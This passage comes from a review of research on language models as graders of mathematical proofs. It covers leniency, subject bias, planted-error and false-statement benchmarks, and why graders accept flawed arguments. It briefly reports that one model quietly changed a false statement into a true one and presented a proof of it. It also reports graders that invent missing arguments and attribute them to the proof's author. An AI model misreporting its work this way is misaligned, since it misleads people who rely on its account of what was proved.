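| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 91% | 62.0% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 87.7% | 60.4% | 18% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 98% | 25.2% | 27% |

GPT-5.2 Pro, which *QEDBench* describes as the strongest grader, passed 38.0% of the proofs that the experts failed, and Llama 4 Maverick passed 74.8%. DeepSeek-V3's overall pass rate was closest to the experts', but only because its wrong acceptances and wrong rejections partly cancelled out. It accepted almost 40% of the flawed proofs and rejected 12.3% of the valid ones.

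The instructions may have made the older models look worse. Each grader had to give a score before explaining it, so models without built-in reasoning had no room to work through the proof first. However, the graders were still lenient when the researchers tried a plain pass-or-fail question and runs that included a written critique. In their critiques, the graders often described a serious flaw but gave it too little weight, and the proof still received a passing or overly generous score.

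### Inflation in combinatorics and harshness in complex analysis

The graders' bias varied by subject. In combinatorics, the average mark was higher than the experts' by 0.36 for Llama 4 Maverick, 0.30 for Qwen 2.5 Max, 0.20 for DeepSeek-V3 and 0.18 for Claude Opus 4.5. In complex analysis, it was lower than the experts' by 0.14 for DeepSeek-V3 and 0.15 for Grok 4.

*QEDBench* attributes the inflation to proofs that look rigorous but contain errors. Many combinatorics proofs require constructing something new, such as an exact pairing between two sets, and a grader that follows only the outline may not notice that the construction fails. The harshness arose in complex analysis, which relies on standard techniques for evaluating integrals, because the models penalised writers for omitting routine steps that experts let them skip.

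Part of the pattern would appear even if a grader treated every subject alike, because a grader can overrate only flawed proofs and underrate only good ones. The models that wrote the proofs did badly in combinatorics, where experts passed 27.3% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's proofs and 9.1% of DeepSeek-Prover-V2's. The same models solved nearly every problem in complex analysis.

If GPT-5.2 Pro had the same two error rates in every subject, it would pass 54% of proofs where experts pass 30%, and 89% where they pass 95%. It would look lenient in the harder subject and harsh in the easier one, even though it read the proofs the same way in both. This effect probably doesn't explain all of DeepSeek-V3's harshness in complex analysis. Overall, DeepSeek-V3 rejected only 12.3% of valid proofs, and it usually deducted less than the full mark when it did, so its average shortfall of 0.14 in complex analysis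 suggests that it was stricter than usual in that subject.

### Why a stricter rubric changed little

A stricter rubric did not bring GPT-5.2 Pro's marks closer to the experts'. The ordinary rubric allows any standard graduate-level theorem. The stricter one imitates a course exam and penalises writers for using advanced theorems without deriving them. With the ordinary rubric, the model's marks correlated with the experts' at 0.69 and differed from them by 0.13 on average. With the stricter rubric, the correlation was 0.67 and the average difference was 0.14.

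*QEDBench* concludes that a model's own standard of rigour largely overrides the instructions, and that better grading will have to come from training. Averaged over the graders, marks fell only slightly, from 0.957 to 0.926 for Gemini 3.0 Pro's proofs and from 0.883 to 0.866 for Claude Sonnet 4.5's.

But the experiment is a poor test of whether strictness helps a grader find errors. The experts marked only with the ordinary rubric, so a model that followed the stricter one perfectly would have disagreed with their marks whenever a correct proof used an advanced theorem. The stricter rubric also mainly changed which methods a writer could use, and both rubrics already described the errors to look for in each problem.

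For the same reason, the result doesn't conflict with *RefGrader*, where marking schemes greatly improved Gemini 2.5 Pro's grading. *RefGrader* compared a detailed scheme with none, while *QEDBench* compares two detailed schemes. GPT-5.2 Pro drafted both *QEDBench* schemes before the experts revised them, which may have made them easier for it to apply than for the other graders.

### Fatal and recoverable errors

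VerifierBench, the part of *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong et al., July 2026) that tests graders, covers similar material with newer models. It contains 888 model-written proofs, including some for problems from doctoral qualifying exams. Experts read each proof and recorded its first fatal error, along with any recoverable errors before it. A fatal error, such as proving only one direction of an equivalence, breaks the whole argument. A recoverable error is local and can be fixed with a small correction.

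Kong and colleagues deliberately chose proofs that are hard to grade. They had a small open model, Intern-S2-Preview-35B, judge each candidate proof several times and dropped those that were trivial to judge. Graders would probably make fewer mistakes on an unfiltered set. The graders also had no rubric or reference solution, while those in *QEDBench* had a rubric for every problem.

The table gives results for seven of the eleven configurations. The fourth column shows the score on flawed proofs when the grader also had to give the right reason. The last column is that score divided by the flaw-catch rate, which gives the average credit for each rejection.

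| Grader | Valid-pass rate | Flaw-catch rate | Score on flawed proofs when reasons count | Average credit per rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1 | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8 | 0.79 |
| GLM-5.2 | 82.5% | 66.9% | 51.5 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.9% | 65.0% | 50.8 | 0.78 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1 | 0.80 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2% | 38.7% | 32.0 | 0.83 |
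| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0 | 0.92 |

Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 are both strong models from 2026, but Opus accepts more proofs, both valid and flawed. Given 100 valid and 100 flawed proofs, Opus would accept about 96 of the valid ones and 62 of the flawed ones. GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, xhigh, would accept about 79 and 27. GPT-5.5 is therefore the better choice for someone who wants to rely on accepted proofs, though it would reject about a fifth of the valid ones. Extra reasoning did not remove this trade-off, as both of GPT-5.5's rates were within a percentage point of these at the next setting down.

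The contrast was sharper on a subset of 91 proofs of doctoral-level problems, where GPT-5.5 accepted 53% of the valid proofs and Opus accepted 96%.

GPT-5.2, grading without a rubric, caught 65% of the flawed proofs in VerifierBench but accepted only 67% of the valid ones. GPT-5.2 Pro, grading with a rubric in *QEDBench*, caught 62% of the flawed proofs and accepted 91% of the valid ones. The rubrics may have helped mainly by showing which omissions were acceptable. However, the models were different versions, and the VerifierBench proofs were harder to judge.

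VerifierBench's definition of a flawed proof probably makes the lenient graders look worse. Kong and colleagues write that a recoverable error doesn't necessarily invalidate a proof, but their scoring counts a proof as valid only if it has no errors, recoverable or not. Under this rule, a grader would have been wrong to accept the proof about closed curves even if the sign slip had been its only error. Opus accepted 62% of the flawed proofs, and some of those may contain only recoverable errors.

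### Right reasons and missed errors

GPT-5.5's score fell from 73.3 to 55.1 when the scoring took its reasons into account. The lower score is an average of partial credits rather than a share of proofs. A rejection earned full credit if the grader found every relevant error and raised no significant false objection. It earned 0.75 if the grader found the fatal error but missed a lesser one or added a minor false objection, and 0.5 if the grader's reasons poorly matched the experts' reasons.

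GPT-5.5's rejections scored 0.75 on average, so up to half of them could have missed the fatal error. Opus's rejections averaged 0.92, so at most about one in six could have. Opus seldom rejected a proof, but it usually had a good reason when it did. A mathematician might therefore take Opus's objections more seriously than GPT-5.5's, but learn less from Opus's approvals.

Kong and colleagues also sorted the errors behind GPT-5.5's false acceptances. Of 112 flawed proofs that it accepted:

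- 74, or 66%, contained reasoning errors, such as false claims, circular arguments and conclusions that do not follow.
- 25, or 22%, contained structural errors, such as an unfinished argument or a reference to the wrong earlier step.
- 11 contained strategic errors, such as a misreading of the problem.
- One contained an assumption error, which means an unsupported premise or a theorem used outside its conditions.
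- One fitted none of these categories.

The weaker Intern-S2-Preview-35B accepted 251 flawed proofs, with a similar mix of errors. Kong and colleagues infer that graders struggle with faults that require considering the whole argument. The counts only partly support this. Reasoning errors may be the most common missed errors because they are the most common errors in the flawed proofs. A false claim or a calculation mistake can also be confined to a single step.

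The false rejections were more uniform. GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict. It treated conventional omissions, equivalent formulations and harmless choices of notation as real errors.

### Twenty-one research proofs

Almost none of GPT-5.5's misses involved a theorem used outside its conditions, perhaps because university proofs rely on well-known theorems whose conditions a model has seen many times. Research proofs often rely on obscure theorems. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, June 2026) tested graders on 21 model-written proofs from First Proof, the February 2026 challenge based on mathematicians' current work. Human experts had found 11 of the proofs valid and 10 invalid.

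All the graders used GPT-5.4, some of them inside OpenAI's coding tool Codex. Three read the proof in an ordinary way, either all at once or sentence by sentence. The fourth followed a stricter procedure:

1. It divides the proof into steps, each with one deduction.
2. It rewrites each step in more detail, without changing the method.
3. It lists every outside result that the step uses, with a proof or a precise source and a note on why the result applies.
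4. It marks the step as verified only if all of those results hold up. It marks a step as flawed only if it can state exactly what is false, and then checks that objection again.
5. It accepts the proof once every step is verified. It rejects the proof if it confirms a flaw or if five further rounds bring no progress.

Sun ran each grader three times and averaged the results. A rejection counted as correct only if the grader also identified a step that was actually wrong.

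| Grader | Valid proofs accepted (of 11) | Invalid proofs correctly rejected (of 10) | Total (of 21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, one reading | 8.3 | 7.7 | 16 |
| Codex, one strict reading | 7.3 | 8 | 15.3 |
| Codex, sentence by sentence | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Codex, strict stepwise procedure | 8 | 10 | 18 |

The ordinary graders rejected most of the invalid proofs. Those they accepted included some that presented false specialist claims convincingly. All three graders repeatedly accepted a proof by Aletheia, Google DeepMind's research agent, about which groups can arise from a certain kind of geometric space.

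Aletheia's proof is meant to reach a contradiction by calculating one number in two ways. The first calculation correctly gives 1 or −1. The second gives 0, but it depends on a rule about the Euler characteristic. For a finite shape, this is the number of vertices minus edges plus faces, and so on with alternating signs. If one finite shape covers another exactly twice, each piece of the covered shape corresponds to two pieces of the covering shape, so the covering shape's Euler characteristic is double the other's. Aletheia states this rule as a general fact and applies it to an infinite space, where there is no finite count to double and the rule can fail. Without the rule, there is no contradiction. Every line after it follows correctly, so a grader that doesn't question the rule will find no other error.

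The stepwise grader rejected this proof in all three runs because it had to find support for the rule. Sun then shortened the proof to isolate the error and ran the same grader on it ten more times, and the grader accepted it once. The grader's reason for calling the step flawed was also questionable. The reason was that the claim contradicted something established earlier, but a proof by contradiction is meant to produce such a conflict.

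The three valid proofs that the stepwise grader failed to confirm depended on unwritten conventions. In one problem, the method divides by the diagonal entries of a matrix. The stated conditions allow those entries to be zero, but specialists assume they are positive. In another, specialists assume that a group is linear, meaning matrices can represent it. When Sun supplied that assumption and an outline of the official solution, the grader confirmed the proof.

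The sample is too small to show that the stricter procedure is better. It rejected one more invalid proof than sentence-by-sentence reading did, but also one more valid proof. Even if a grader rejects ten out of ten invalid proofs, its underlying false acceptance rate could plausibly be as high as 26%. The stricter procedure also rejects a proof when it cannot determine whether a step is correct, so it will reject some valid proofs by design.

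A single request to Gemini 3.1 Pro to find "any flaws or nontrivial gaps" gave the right result for all 21 proofs. Sun suspects that Gemini had learned from public discussion of First Proof. That is plausible, but it makes it hard to know how much GPT-5.4's results also depended on that discussion. Sun discarded runs whose logs showed direct contact with it.

A smaller audit, *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (Banerjee and Bhattacharjee, 2026), also points to outside theorems as a weak spot. It examined eight First Proof attempts by Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a manual review found an important unsupported premise in every one. An automatic check searched for phrases such as "fundamental result" or "standard argument" and had a small Gemini model judge the sentences that contained them. It caught the unsupported premise in four proofs. In one of the proofs it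 missed, Gemini 2.5 Flash applied a real theorem about certain integrals to a modified integral that the theorem does not cover. A search for suspicious wording can't find such an error because the citation looks normal.

### Minor and major revisions

All of these comparisons treat the experts' verdicts as correct, but experts can agree that a research proof has a gap and still disagree about whether the gap invalidates the proof.

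The organisers of First Proof ran into this in June 2026. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, describe how 30 mathematicians graded 39 solutions to ten new problems by four AI systems. Two or three specialists read each solution without knowing which system had written it, and the editors combined their reports into one of four ratings:

- **Essentially flawless:** any disagreement is about style.
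- **Minor revisions:** there are a few errors that a mathematician could readily correct.
- **Major revisions:** the strategy may work, but a flaw in carrying it out would take significant work to repair.
- **Reject:** the strategy is not clearly salvageable.

The two highest ratings count as a pass. Some referees asked where the boundaries between ratings lay, so the editors gave them a rule for solutions with a mathematical error or gap. The revision was minor if the referee would trust a mathematician from the right field to fix the problem with "no need to review their correction", and major otherwise.

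This rule makes the rating depend on the referee's knowledge as well as on the proof. AI solutions often explained routine parts in great detail and passed quickly over the hardest steps, sometimes by appealing to "standard arguments" or citing papers that did not contain the claimed result. If the missing argument really is standard, a specialist who knows it can call the gap minor, but a referee who has never seen it has to work it out or assume that the core of the proof is missing. In an article from Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, the organiser Mohammed Abouzaid describes "how hard it is to check these solutions" as one of the main findings.

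Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* gives scores as ranges because some answers were on the border between passing and failing. The best system, built by academics in Zurich and Aarhus, solved six or seven of the ten problems, and ChatGPT-5.5 Pro solved four or five. The organisers changed the scoring rules for a third batch in October 2026, and *From Solvers to Research* warns against combining its success rate with the previous batch's. A pass in the third batch still allows minor errors.

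### How the boundary changes a grader's score

A grader's error rates depend on where a study draws the line between acceptable and flawed proofs. A proof with one small miscalculation that any reader could correct would pass in First Proof's second batch, score 0.75 and fail in *QEDBench*, and count as flawed in VerifierBench. A grader that accepted it would be right in the first case and wrong in the other two. Small test sets magnify the effect. If a grader accepts one of ten flawed proofs, its flaw-catch rate is 90%, but the rate rises to 100% if the experts decide that the accepted proof needed only minor revisions.

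*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* left out the doubtful cases when it turned the second batch into a test for graders. It dropped one system whose proofs contained too many errors, then kept only solutions that every referee had rated essentially flawless or every referee had rated as needing major revisions. Only 16 of the 39 solutions remained, 13 of them flawed. This makes the labels more reliable, but the test can't measure how graders handle borderline proofs.

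Even in these clear cases, GPT-5.5, with web search and instructions to check every cited result, found only 54% of the 24 errors that the referees had reported. About a quarter of its objections matched none of those errors. Repeating the check several times barely increased the number of errors found, so the model tended to miss the same ones each time. The share of flawed proofs it accepted could be lower than 46%, since finding one of several errors is enough to reject a proof. A separate GPT-5.5 call compiled the list of errors from the referees' reports, and GPT-5.5 also judged which objections matched it, so some of the matches may be wrong.

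The same researchers collected 100 research papers whose authors had later corrected an error. GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller model, missed roughly 40% of the 109 known errors even after eight attempts at each paper. This figure counts every error equally, though some matter much more than others. One author reported "minor corrections" to a theorem and a lemma, while another wrote that a mistake affected the main result, which might now be false.

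A grader can rate the severity of a proof's faults instead of sorting every gap into one of two classes. *SnapJudge* (2026), an October study of how to detect AI-written scientific text, includes a small test of this approach with GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model than the other graders here. The prompt tells the model to assume that the proof has some problem, because every published proof compresses some steps, and to rate the problem from 0 to 10. The test used 17 flawed proofs from papers withdrawn from a machine-learning conference, whose reviewers had pointed out the flaws, and 13 control proofs that reviewers had described as correct.

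The model gave a flawed proof a higher severity score than a correct one with probability 0.81. This is clearly better than chance, but in almost a fifth of pairs of one flawed and one correct proof, the model did not rate the flawed proof as worse. Accepting or rejecting a single proof by its score also requires a cut-off, and 30 proofs are too few to choose one reliably.

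## Tests with planted errors and false statements

When experts disagree about whether a gap in a proof is fatal, some of a grader's apparent mistakes are open to dispute. A tester can avoid part of this problem by putting an error into a correct proof. The tester then knows that the proof is flawed, where the flaw is and what kind it is, so a grader that passes the proof has clearly made a mistake.

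Planted errors are less realistic than a model's own, as Pandit and colleagues pointed out. Whoever plants them may prefer errors that are easy to insert, while a model's own errors tend to occur where it could not complete the argument.

### Trojan-Bench

In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) built Trojan-Bench, a test of 48 solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USAMO. They took correct solutions and marking schemes from the MathArena website. For each new solution, they picked a target mark at random and altered a correct solution so that it would earn that mark under the scheme. Two people then independently marked each new solution.

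One of their hand-written examples uses Problem 1, which fixes positive integers k and d. The task is to prove that for every large enough odd n, all the digits of nᵏ in base 2n are greater than d. The correct solution runs roughly like this:

- Number the digits from the right, starting at 0. For i below k, digit i is the whole-number part of r/2ⁱ, where r is the remainder when nᵏ⁻ⁱ is divided by 2ⁱ⁺¹n.
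- Both nᵏ⁻ⁱ and 2ⁱ⁺¹n are multiples of n, so r is too. It is not 0, because an even number cannot divide an odd one. So r is at least n.
- Digit i is therefore at least the whole-number part of n/2ⁱ, which is greater than d once n exceeds 2ᵏ⁻¹(d + 1).
- Since nᵏ is less than (2n)ᵏ, it has at most k digits, and the argument has covered them all.

The flawed version leaves out the last step. Every remaining line is true, but the proof no longer rules out other digits. The marking scheme gives one point for this step, so the solution is worth 6 out of 7. A grader has to notice a missing step, which is harder than noticing a false one. However, any reader could supply the missing line, and this proof would not count as flawed in a study that treated 6-point proofs as valid.

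Other planted errors are more serious. Ospanov and colleagues list 71 of them: 27 logical gaps, 18 misapplied theorems, 12 conceptual errors such as a wrong construction, 8 calculation errors and 6 incomplete justifications. They used logical gaps most because these were the easiest to control and spot, so the mix is no guide to the errors that models make.

Planting an error also doesn't determine how many points a grader should deduct for it. The two experts gave the same mark to only 58% of the solutions, though they were within one point of each other on 85%. Ospanov and colleagues measure agreement mainly by quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises each disagreement by the square of its size. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. The experts' kappa was 0.76.

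The newest graders were DeepSeek's V4 models, from April 2026, and none of OpenAI's was newer than GPT-5. Even with a reference solution and the marking scheme, no model reached 0.70, a minimum that Ospanov and colleagues take from guidance on automated scoring in education. DeepSeek-V4-Flash came closest, with 0.69 when the researchers averaged 16 gradings of each solution. Without the reference solution and scheme, the highest score was 0.53, by GPT-5 mini. With so few solutions, the difference between 0.69 and the experts' 0.76 could be due to chance, but most models were much further behind.

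The table gives results for single gradings, averaged over repeated runs. "Over-marking" is the grader's mark minus the experts' mark, in points out of 7, on average, so a negative number means the grader was too harsh.

| Grader | Kappa with reference and scheme | Over-marking with reference and scheme | Kappa without | Over-marking without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reasoning on | 0.63 | −0.6 | 0.40 | −1.4 |
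| GPT-5 | 0.56 | +1.0 | 0.44 | −0.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.47 | +1.4 | 0.37 | +1.6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.42 | +1.5 | 0.46 | −0.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.29 | +1.9 | 0.45 | −0.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.28 | +1.9 | 0.37 | −1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reasoning off | 0.23 | +2.1 | 0.07 | −2.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | +3.1 | 0.04 | +0.8 |

GPT-4o, a model from 2024, gave about 3 points too many on average, which is about as generous as giving every solution full marks. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was the clear exception to the over-marking when it reasoned before answering, but it was among the most generous graders with reasoning off.

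As in *Proof or Bluff?*, inflated marks don't show how many flawed solutions the graders would have accepted. Ospanov and colleagues describe individual flawed solutions that received full marks, but they don't report how many did overall.

### How a marking scheme can raise the mark

Most of the models in the table graded generously when they had the reference solution and marking scheme and harshly when they had neither. Kimi K2.5 produced the most extreme case, on a solution to Problem 6, which is about sharing out cupcakes arranged in a circle. Experts gave the solution 0. Kimi gave it 7 points in all 16 gradings with the scheme, but an average of 0.7 without it. In one grading without the scheme, Kimi called the solution's central construction a "fundamental misunderstanding", though with the scheme it accepted the same construction as "a viable reformulation".

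Gemini 3 Pro made a milder version of this mistake on another grading of Problem 6. A correct proof links each person to groups of neighbouring cupcakes and then applies Hall's theorem, which gives a condition for matching everyone to something different. The flawed solution links people to single cupcakes, so the theorem no longer gives the result the proof needs. Gemini deducted points for the wrong links but gave full credit for the later steps that relied on them. Its marks averaged 5.25, while the experts gave 0.

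Ospanov and colleagues explain that a scheme divides the grading into separate decisions, so a grader can award the point for Hall's theorem because the solution uses it, without checking whether the earlier steps justify using it. They think weaker models are especially prone to this. In the table, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash agreed more with the experts when given the reference and scheme, but GPT-5 mini, Qwen3.5-27B and Kimi K2.5 agreed less. The large benefit that *RefGrader* found for Gemini 2.5 Pro may therefore not extend to weaker graders.

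The design of Trojan-Bench may also exaggerate the problem. A solution made by altering the official one keeps its outline and much of its wording, so it matches the marking scheme unusually well. A model's own failed attempt would often match the scheme less closely.

In another case, a solution to Problem 5 contained an off-by-one index that left a gap in an induction argument. The experts gave the solution 5, but Gemini 3 Pro gave it 7 in all 16 gradings. In one grading, it mentioned the wrong index but dismissed it as "a minor typographical error". Detecting more errors would not have helped there, because the grader had found the error but misjudged how much it mattered.

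### MABGrader

Ospanov and colleagues also propose a grading procedure, MABGrader, to counter this generosity. The model first writes the best case it can for each mark from 0 to 7. It then acts as a judge and rates how fair each case is, from 1 to 5. The judge has 16 ratings to spend, and a standard algorithm for "multi-armed bandit" problems, which involve choosing repeatedly among options of unknown value, decides which mark to examine next. It picks the mark with the highest value of

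average rating so far + c × √(2 ln t ÷ number of times examined)

where t is the round, c is a constant and the ratings are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The second term favours marks that the judge has rarely examined.

With the reference and scheme, MABGrader raised Gemini 3 Pro's kappa from 0.45 to 0.63 and cut its over-marking from about 1.4 points to 0.3. A majority vote over 16 ordinary gradings had made almost no difference, because the 16 gradings usually agreed. Across four models, MABGrader's kappa was on average 26.4% higher than that of ProofGrader, an earlier grading prompt used with a majority vote. The gain ranged from zero for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which had not been over-marking, to 39% for Qwen3.5-27B.

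The bandit algorithm contributed little. Qwen3.5-27B reached 0.56 when the judge rated every mark five times, against 0.57 with the full procedure. Most of the benefit seems to come from making the model argue for low marks that it would not otherwise consider. The procedure can also overcorrect, as when Qwen3.5-27B went from over-marking by 1.8 points to under-marking by 1.0. In the Problem 5 case, the judge found the arguments for 5 and 7 equally good, and the program chose 5 because it breaks ties in favour of the lower mark. That rule will sometimes penalise a valid proof. It also conflicts with the paper's main description of the algorithm, in which ties are broken at random.

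### Do planted errors resemble real ones?

Planting errors by hand is slow, so Ospanov and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 produce 200 more flawed solutions. They gave the model a problem, its solution, the marking scheme and the number of points to lose on each item. The model wrote a flawed solution, critiqued it as a grader would, and revised it until the solution earned the intended marks in two critiques in a row or five rounds had passed. When experts marked 50 of the results, their marks matched the intended ones exactly for 67% and were within one point for 83%.

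Graders also agreed less with the correct marks on the hand-made set. On USAMO 2025 solutions, their kappa averaged 0.07 lower than on the machine-made set. A benchmark whose errors all come from a model may therefore make graders look slightly better than one whose errors come from people. PRMBench, which tests process reward models, also uses a model to insert errors into correct solutions, so its errors may be unrealistic too. Because it tests judgments of individual steps, it doesn't require a decision about how many marks an error should lose.

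Ospanov and colleagues accept that planted and natural errors have different distributions, but they offer some evidence that the two overlap. They trained Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B on the machine-made solutions and tested it on ProofBench, whose flawed proofs contain models' own errors. The model's kappa rose from 0.70 to 0.79, and its over-marking fell from 1.1 points to 0.15. The kappa of the larger Qwen3.5-27B rose only from 0.80 to 0.81. The smaller model could have improved by becoming stricter in general, without getting better at recognising particular errors.

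A grader can score very differently on the two kinds of test. Given a reference solution and marking scheme, Qwen3.5-27B before training had a kappa of 0.80 on ProofBench but only 0.36 on Trojan-Bench. One likely reason is that many model-written proofs are either complete or nearly worthless, which makes them easy to rank, while Trojan-Bench consists largely of official solutions with a few damaged parts. In contrast, Phan and colleagues found that models recovered more often from planted errors than from natural ones, but their planted errors were plain false sums. Planted errors can be easier or harder than natural ones depending on who plants them and how, so a grader's score on one such test is weak evidence of its error rate on ordinary proofs.

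### Proofs of false statements

Testers can also obtain proofs that are certain to be flawed by asking a model to prove a false statement. Any complete "proof" must contain an error. This error is more realistic than a planted one because the model made it itself, but the tester doesn't know where it is.

BrokenArXiv, which Dekoninck and colleagues describe in *Beyond Benchmarks*, asks models to prove statements that recent research papers show to be false. One early example concerns Lights Out, a game played on a network of points, each with a light that starts on. Pressing a point switches its own light and those of its neighbours. A network is "extremal" if pressing every point is the only way to turn all the lights off. The false statement is that a network is extremal exactly when every point has an even number of neighbours and there is an odd number of perfect matchings, which are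 ways to pair up all the points along the links. The true theorem counts all matchings, including those that leave some points unpaired.

Four points joined in a square refute the false version. Pressing all four points toggles each light three times, which turns it off. No other combination turns off every light, so the square is extremal, but it has two perfect matchings, an even number. Most models found this counterexample. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, failed in three of four attempts. It "proved" the false statement once and twice changed it to a true one without saying so.

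The example also shows that this design is limited as a test of graders, because anyone who thinks of the square can reject every proof of the statement without reading it. A correct rejection may therefore show only that the grader can recognize the statement as false, not that it can find the faulty step.

BrokenArXiv tests the models that write proofs. A model serving as judge is told that the statement is false and only classifies whether the response claims to prove it, changes it, admits failure or rejects it. The judge agreed with a human on 95 of 100 responses, and three of the five disagreements were the human's mistakes. The judge is reliable because it never has to check the mathematics. Testing graders would require giving them the false proofs without revealing that the statements are false.

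Dekoninck and colleagues ran two side experiments that come closer to grading. In the first, models judged whether statements were true or false, without writing or reading a proof. The test used 56 false statements from March 2026 and the true statements they were based on. Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly judged 81.3% of the true statements but only 60.7% of the false ones. GLM 5.1 scored 63.4% and 49.1%, and Step 3.5 Flash scored 52.7% and 41.1%. All three leaned towards accepting statements as true. If every response gave a verdict, Step 3.5 Flash called 59% of the false statements true, slightly more than the 52.7% for true ones, so it could not tell them apart. A grader with this tendency would start out inclined to believe the conclusion of a flawed proof.

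In the second experiment, the same models could criticise and revise their attempted proofs up to twice. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy rose from 13.8% to 34.8% and Step 3.5 Flash's from 7.1% to 27.8%, but GLM 5.1's barely changed, from 12.1% to 12.5%. The critiques do not seem to have been too lenient. GLM averaged 3.00 attempts out of a possible three, which suggests that its critique never approved an early attempt. Dekoninck and colleagues found that the models mostly tried to repair the flawed proof when they should have rejected the statement as false.

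Newer models are much less likely to produce such proofs. In August 2026, GPT-6 Astra did not claim a proof in any of its 168 responses to false statements. It identified the statement as false in 77 and reported finding no proof in the other 91. On the September set, GPT-6.1 Sol claimed a full proof in 2 of 106 attempts at false statements and in 70 of 106 attempts at the corresponding true ones. If true and false statements were equally common, 97% of its claimed proofs would be of true statements, although some of those proofs could still be flawed. Other models do worse. Gemini 4 Argon, for example, scored between 40% and 54% on the editions from August to October, while a model that always declined to give a proof would have scored 67%.

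GPT-6.1 Sol's two false proofs were of the same statement, and both cited a well-known theorem from 1996 that a new paper had just refuted. This kind of error is hard for any grader to catch, because checking the citation would only confirm that the theorem was published and stated correctly. Catching it requires knowledge of the new paper or a check of the old proof.

### Proofs in a minimal formal language

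A tester can also remove doubt about the labels by writing proofs in a language that a program can check. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, do this with a set of tasks called ProofGrid, which include writing proofs, checking them and filling gaps. Most of the proofs use a small language for elementary logic, with rules short enough to fit in a prompt. The statements have no subject matter, so a model can't rely on remembered theorems. The researchers tested 24 models released since late 2024.

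Arkoudas and Batzoglou found that models often wrote proofs containing faulty steps that the same models rejected when given those steps in isolation. They call this epistemic instability and report that even the best models show a high degree of it. The models could apply the rule in question but did not do so consistently. Some also reversed their verdict partway through an answer or changed what they counted as correct reasoning.

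A program's verdict still depends on how strict the program is. In one task, Gemini 2.5 Pro planned a sound proof but made a mistake in writing it down. In the proof language, "p and q and r" means "p and (q and r)", so the rule that extracts the left-hand part gives p. Gemini wrote "p and q" instead, so the step is wrong and the proof fails. Arkoudas and Batzoglou consider the error trivial, and they built a second checker that ignores such mistakes. It also allows a model to confuse p with "not not p" or swap the two halves of an "and".

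In these tests, as with ordinary proofs, a grader's score depends on how strict the tester's standard is. A model that rejected Gemini's proof would be right under the strict rules but too harsh under the tolerant ones. VerifierBench counted objections to harmless notation as false rejections, but in a strict formal language a misread bracket is a real error that a grader should object to. A model that seems to reject too much in one setting may be applying a standard that would be correct in the other.

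A grader of formal proofs also never has to decide whether an omission is acceptable, which is one of the hardest parts of grading. Every step must name the rule that justifies it, so a writer can't skip an argument by calling it standard.

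## Why graders accept flawed arguments, and when several make the same mistake

Proofs ordinarily leave some steps to the reader, and a grader that fills in too much can accept a flawed proof because it has supplied the missing argument itself. Naik and colleagues saw this when they read what graders wrote before accepting flawed olympiad proofs. It is one of several proposed causes of false acceptance. Most of the evidence for these causes comes from reading transcripts or from correlations, and only a few experiments have changed one factor and measured the effect.

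### Copying the error or repairing it

Naik and colleagues describe two patterns in the transcripts. In one, the grader repeats the faulty inference almost word for word and endorses it. In the other, it invents an argument to fill a gap and attributes it to the proof's author. They illustrate each pattern with a proof that gpt-oss-120b accepted when prompted only to analyse the solution and decide whether it was correct.

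The first proof combines inequalities in an invalid way. A simple example of this kind of mistake is concluding from a < b and c < d that a − c < b − d. With a = 1, b = 2, c = 0 and d = 5, this would give 1 < −3, which is false. The grader repeated the proof's combination of inequalities and accepted it without investigating further. The researchers then gave the same model a prompt called Logic Chain Verifier, with instructions to identify each claim, list the premises and check whether the conclusion follows. With this prompt, the model found the error.

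The second proof divides the problem into cases but doesn't cover all of them. The grader made up the missing justification and passed the proof. Another prompt, Proof Repair, asks the grader what it would have to change to make the proof correct, and tells it to reject the proof if it can name a specific change. With this prompt, the grader reported the incomplete case analysis.

Naik and colleagues report that both patterns are prevalent across the models they tested, but they give no counts, so the patterns could explain most false acceptances or only some. A transcript also doesn't prove what caused a verdict. Zhou and colleagues' experiments on strictness suggested that a model's verdict may be fixed before it writes the explanation. In that case, the model would copy the faulty step because it had already accepted it. The changed prompts are better evidence, because the model and the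 proof stayed the same while the verdict changed, but these are two examples that the researchers chose.

Naik and colleagues also ran a larger experiment on 140 flawed proofs. An AI coding agent searched for general-purpose prompts that would together lead gpt-oss-120b to the right error in as many proofs as possible. For all but three proofs, at least one of twelve prompts worked. They conclude that small models can find most errors, but not reliably with ordinary prompts.

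That conclusion is probably too strong. The agent tuned the prompts on the same 140 proofs, and a proof counted as a success if any of the twelve attempts found the error. The strictest prompt found only 108 errors on its own. Some of the prompts also rejected more than a third of valid proofs, and a grader that raises enough objections will find many real errors. However, the prompts partly worked on other models too. With them, gpt-oss-20b reported errors in 137 of the proofs and Qwen3.5-35B in 90, and about 85% of these matched the known errors.

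Weaker graders may be more likely to copy a bad inference because they can't see what is wrong with it. But filling a gap requires thinking of a plausible argument, so stronger solvers could be more prone to gap-filling, though Naik and colleagues did not test this.

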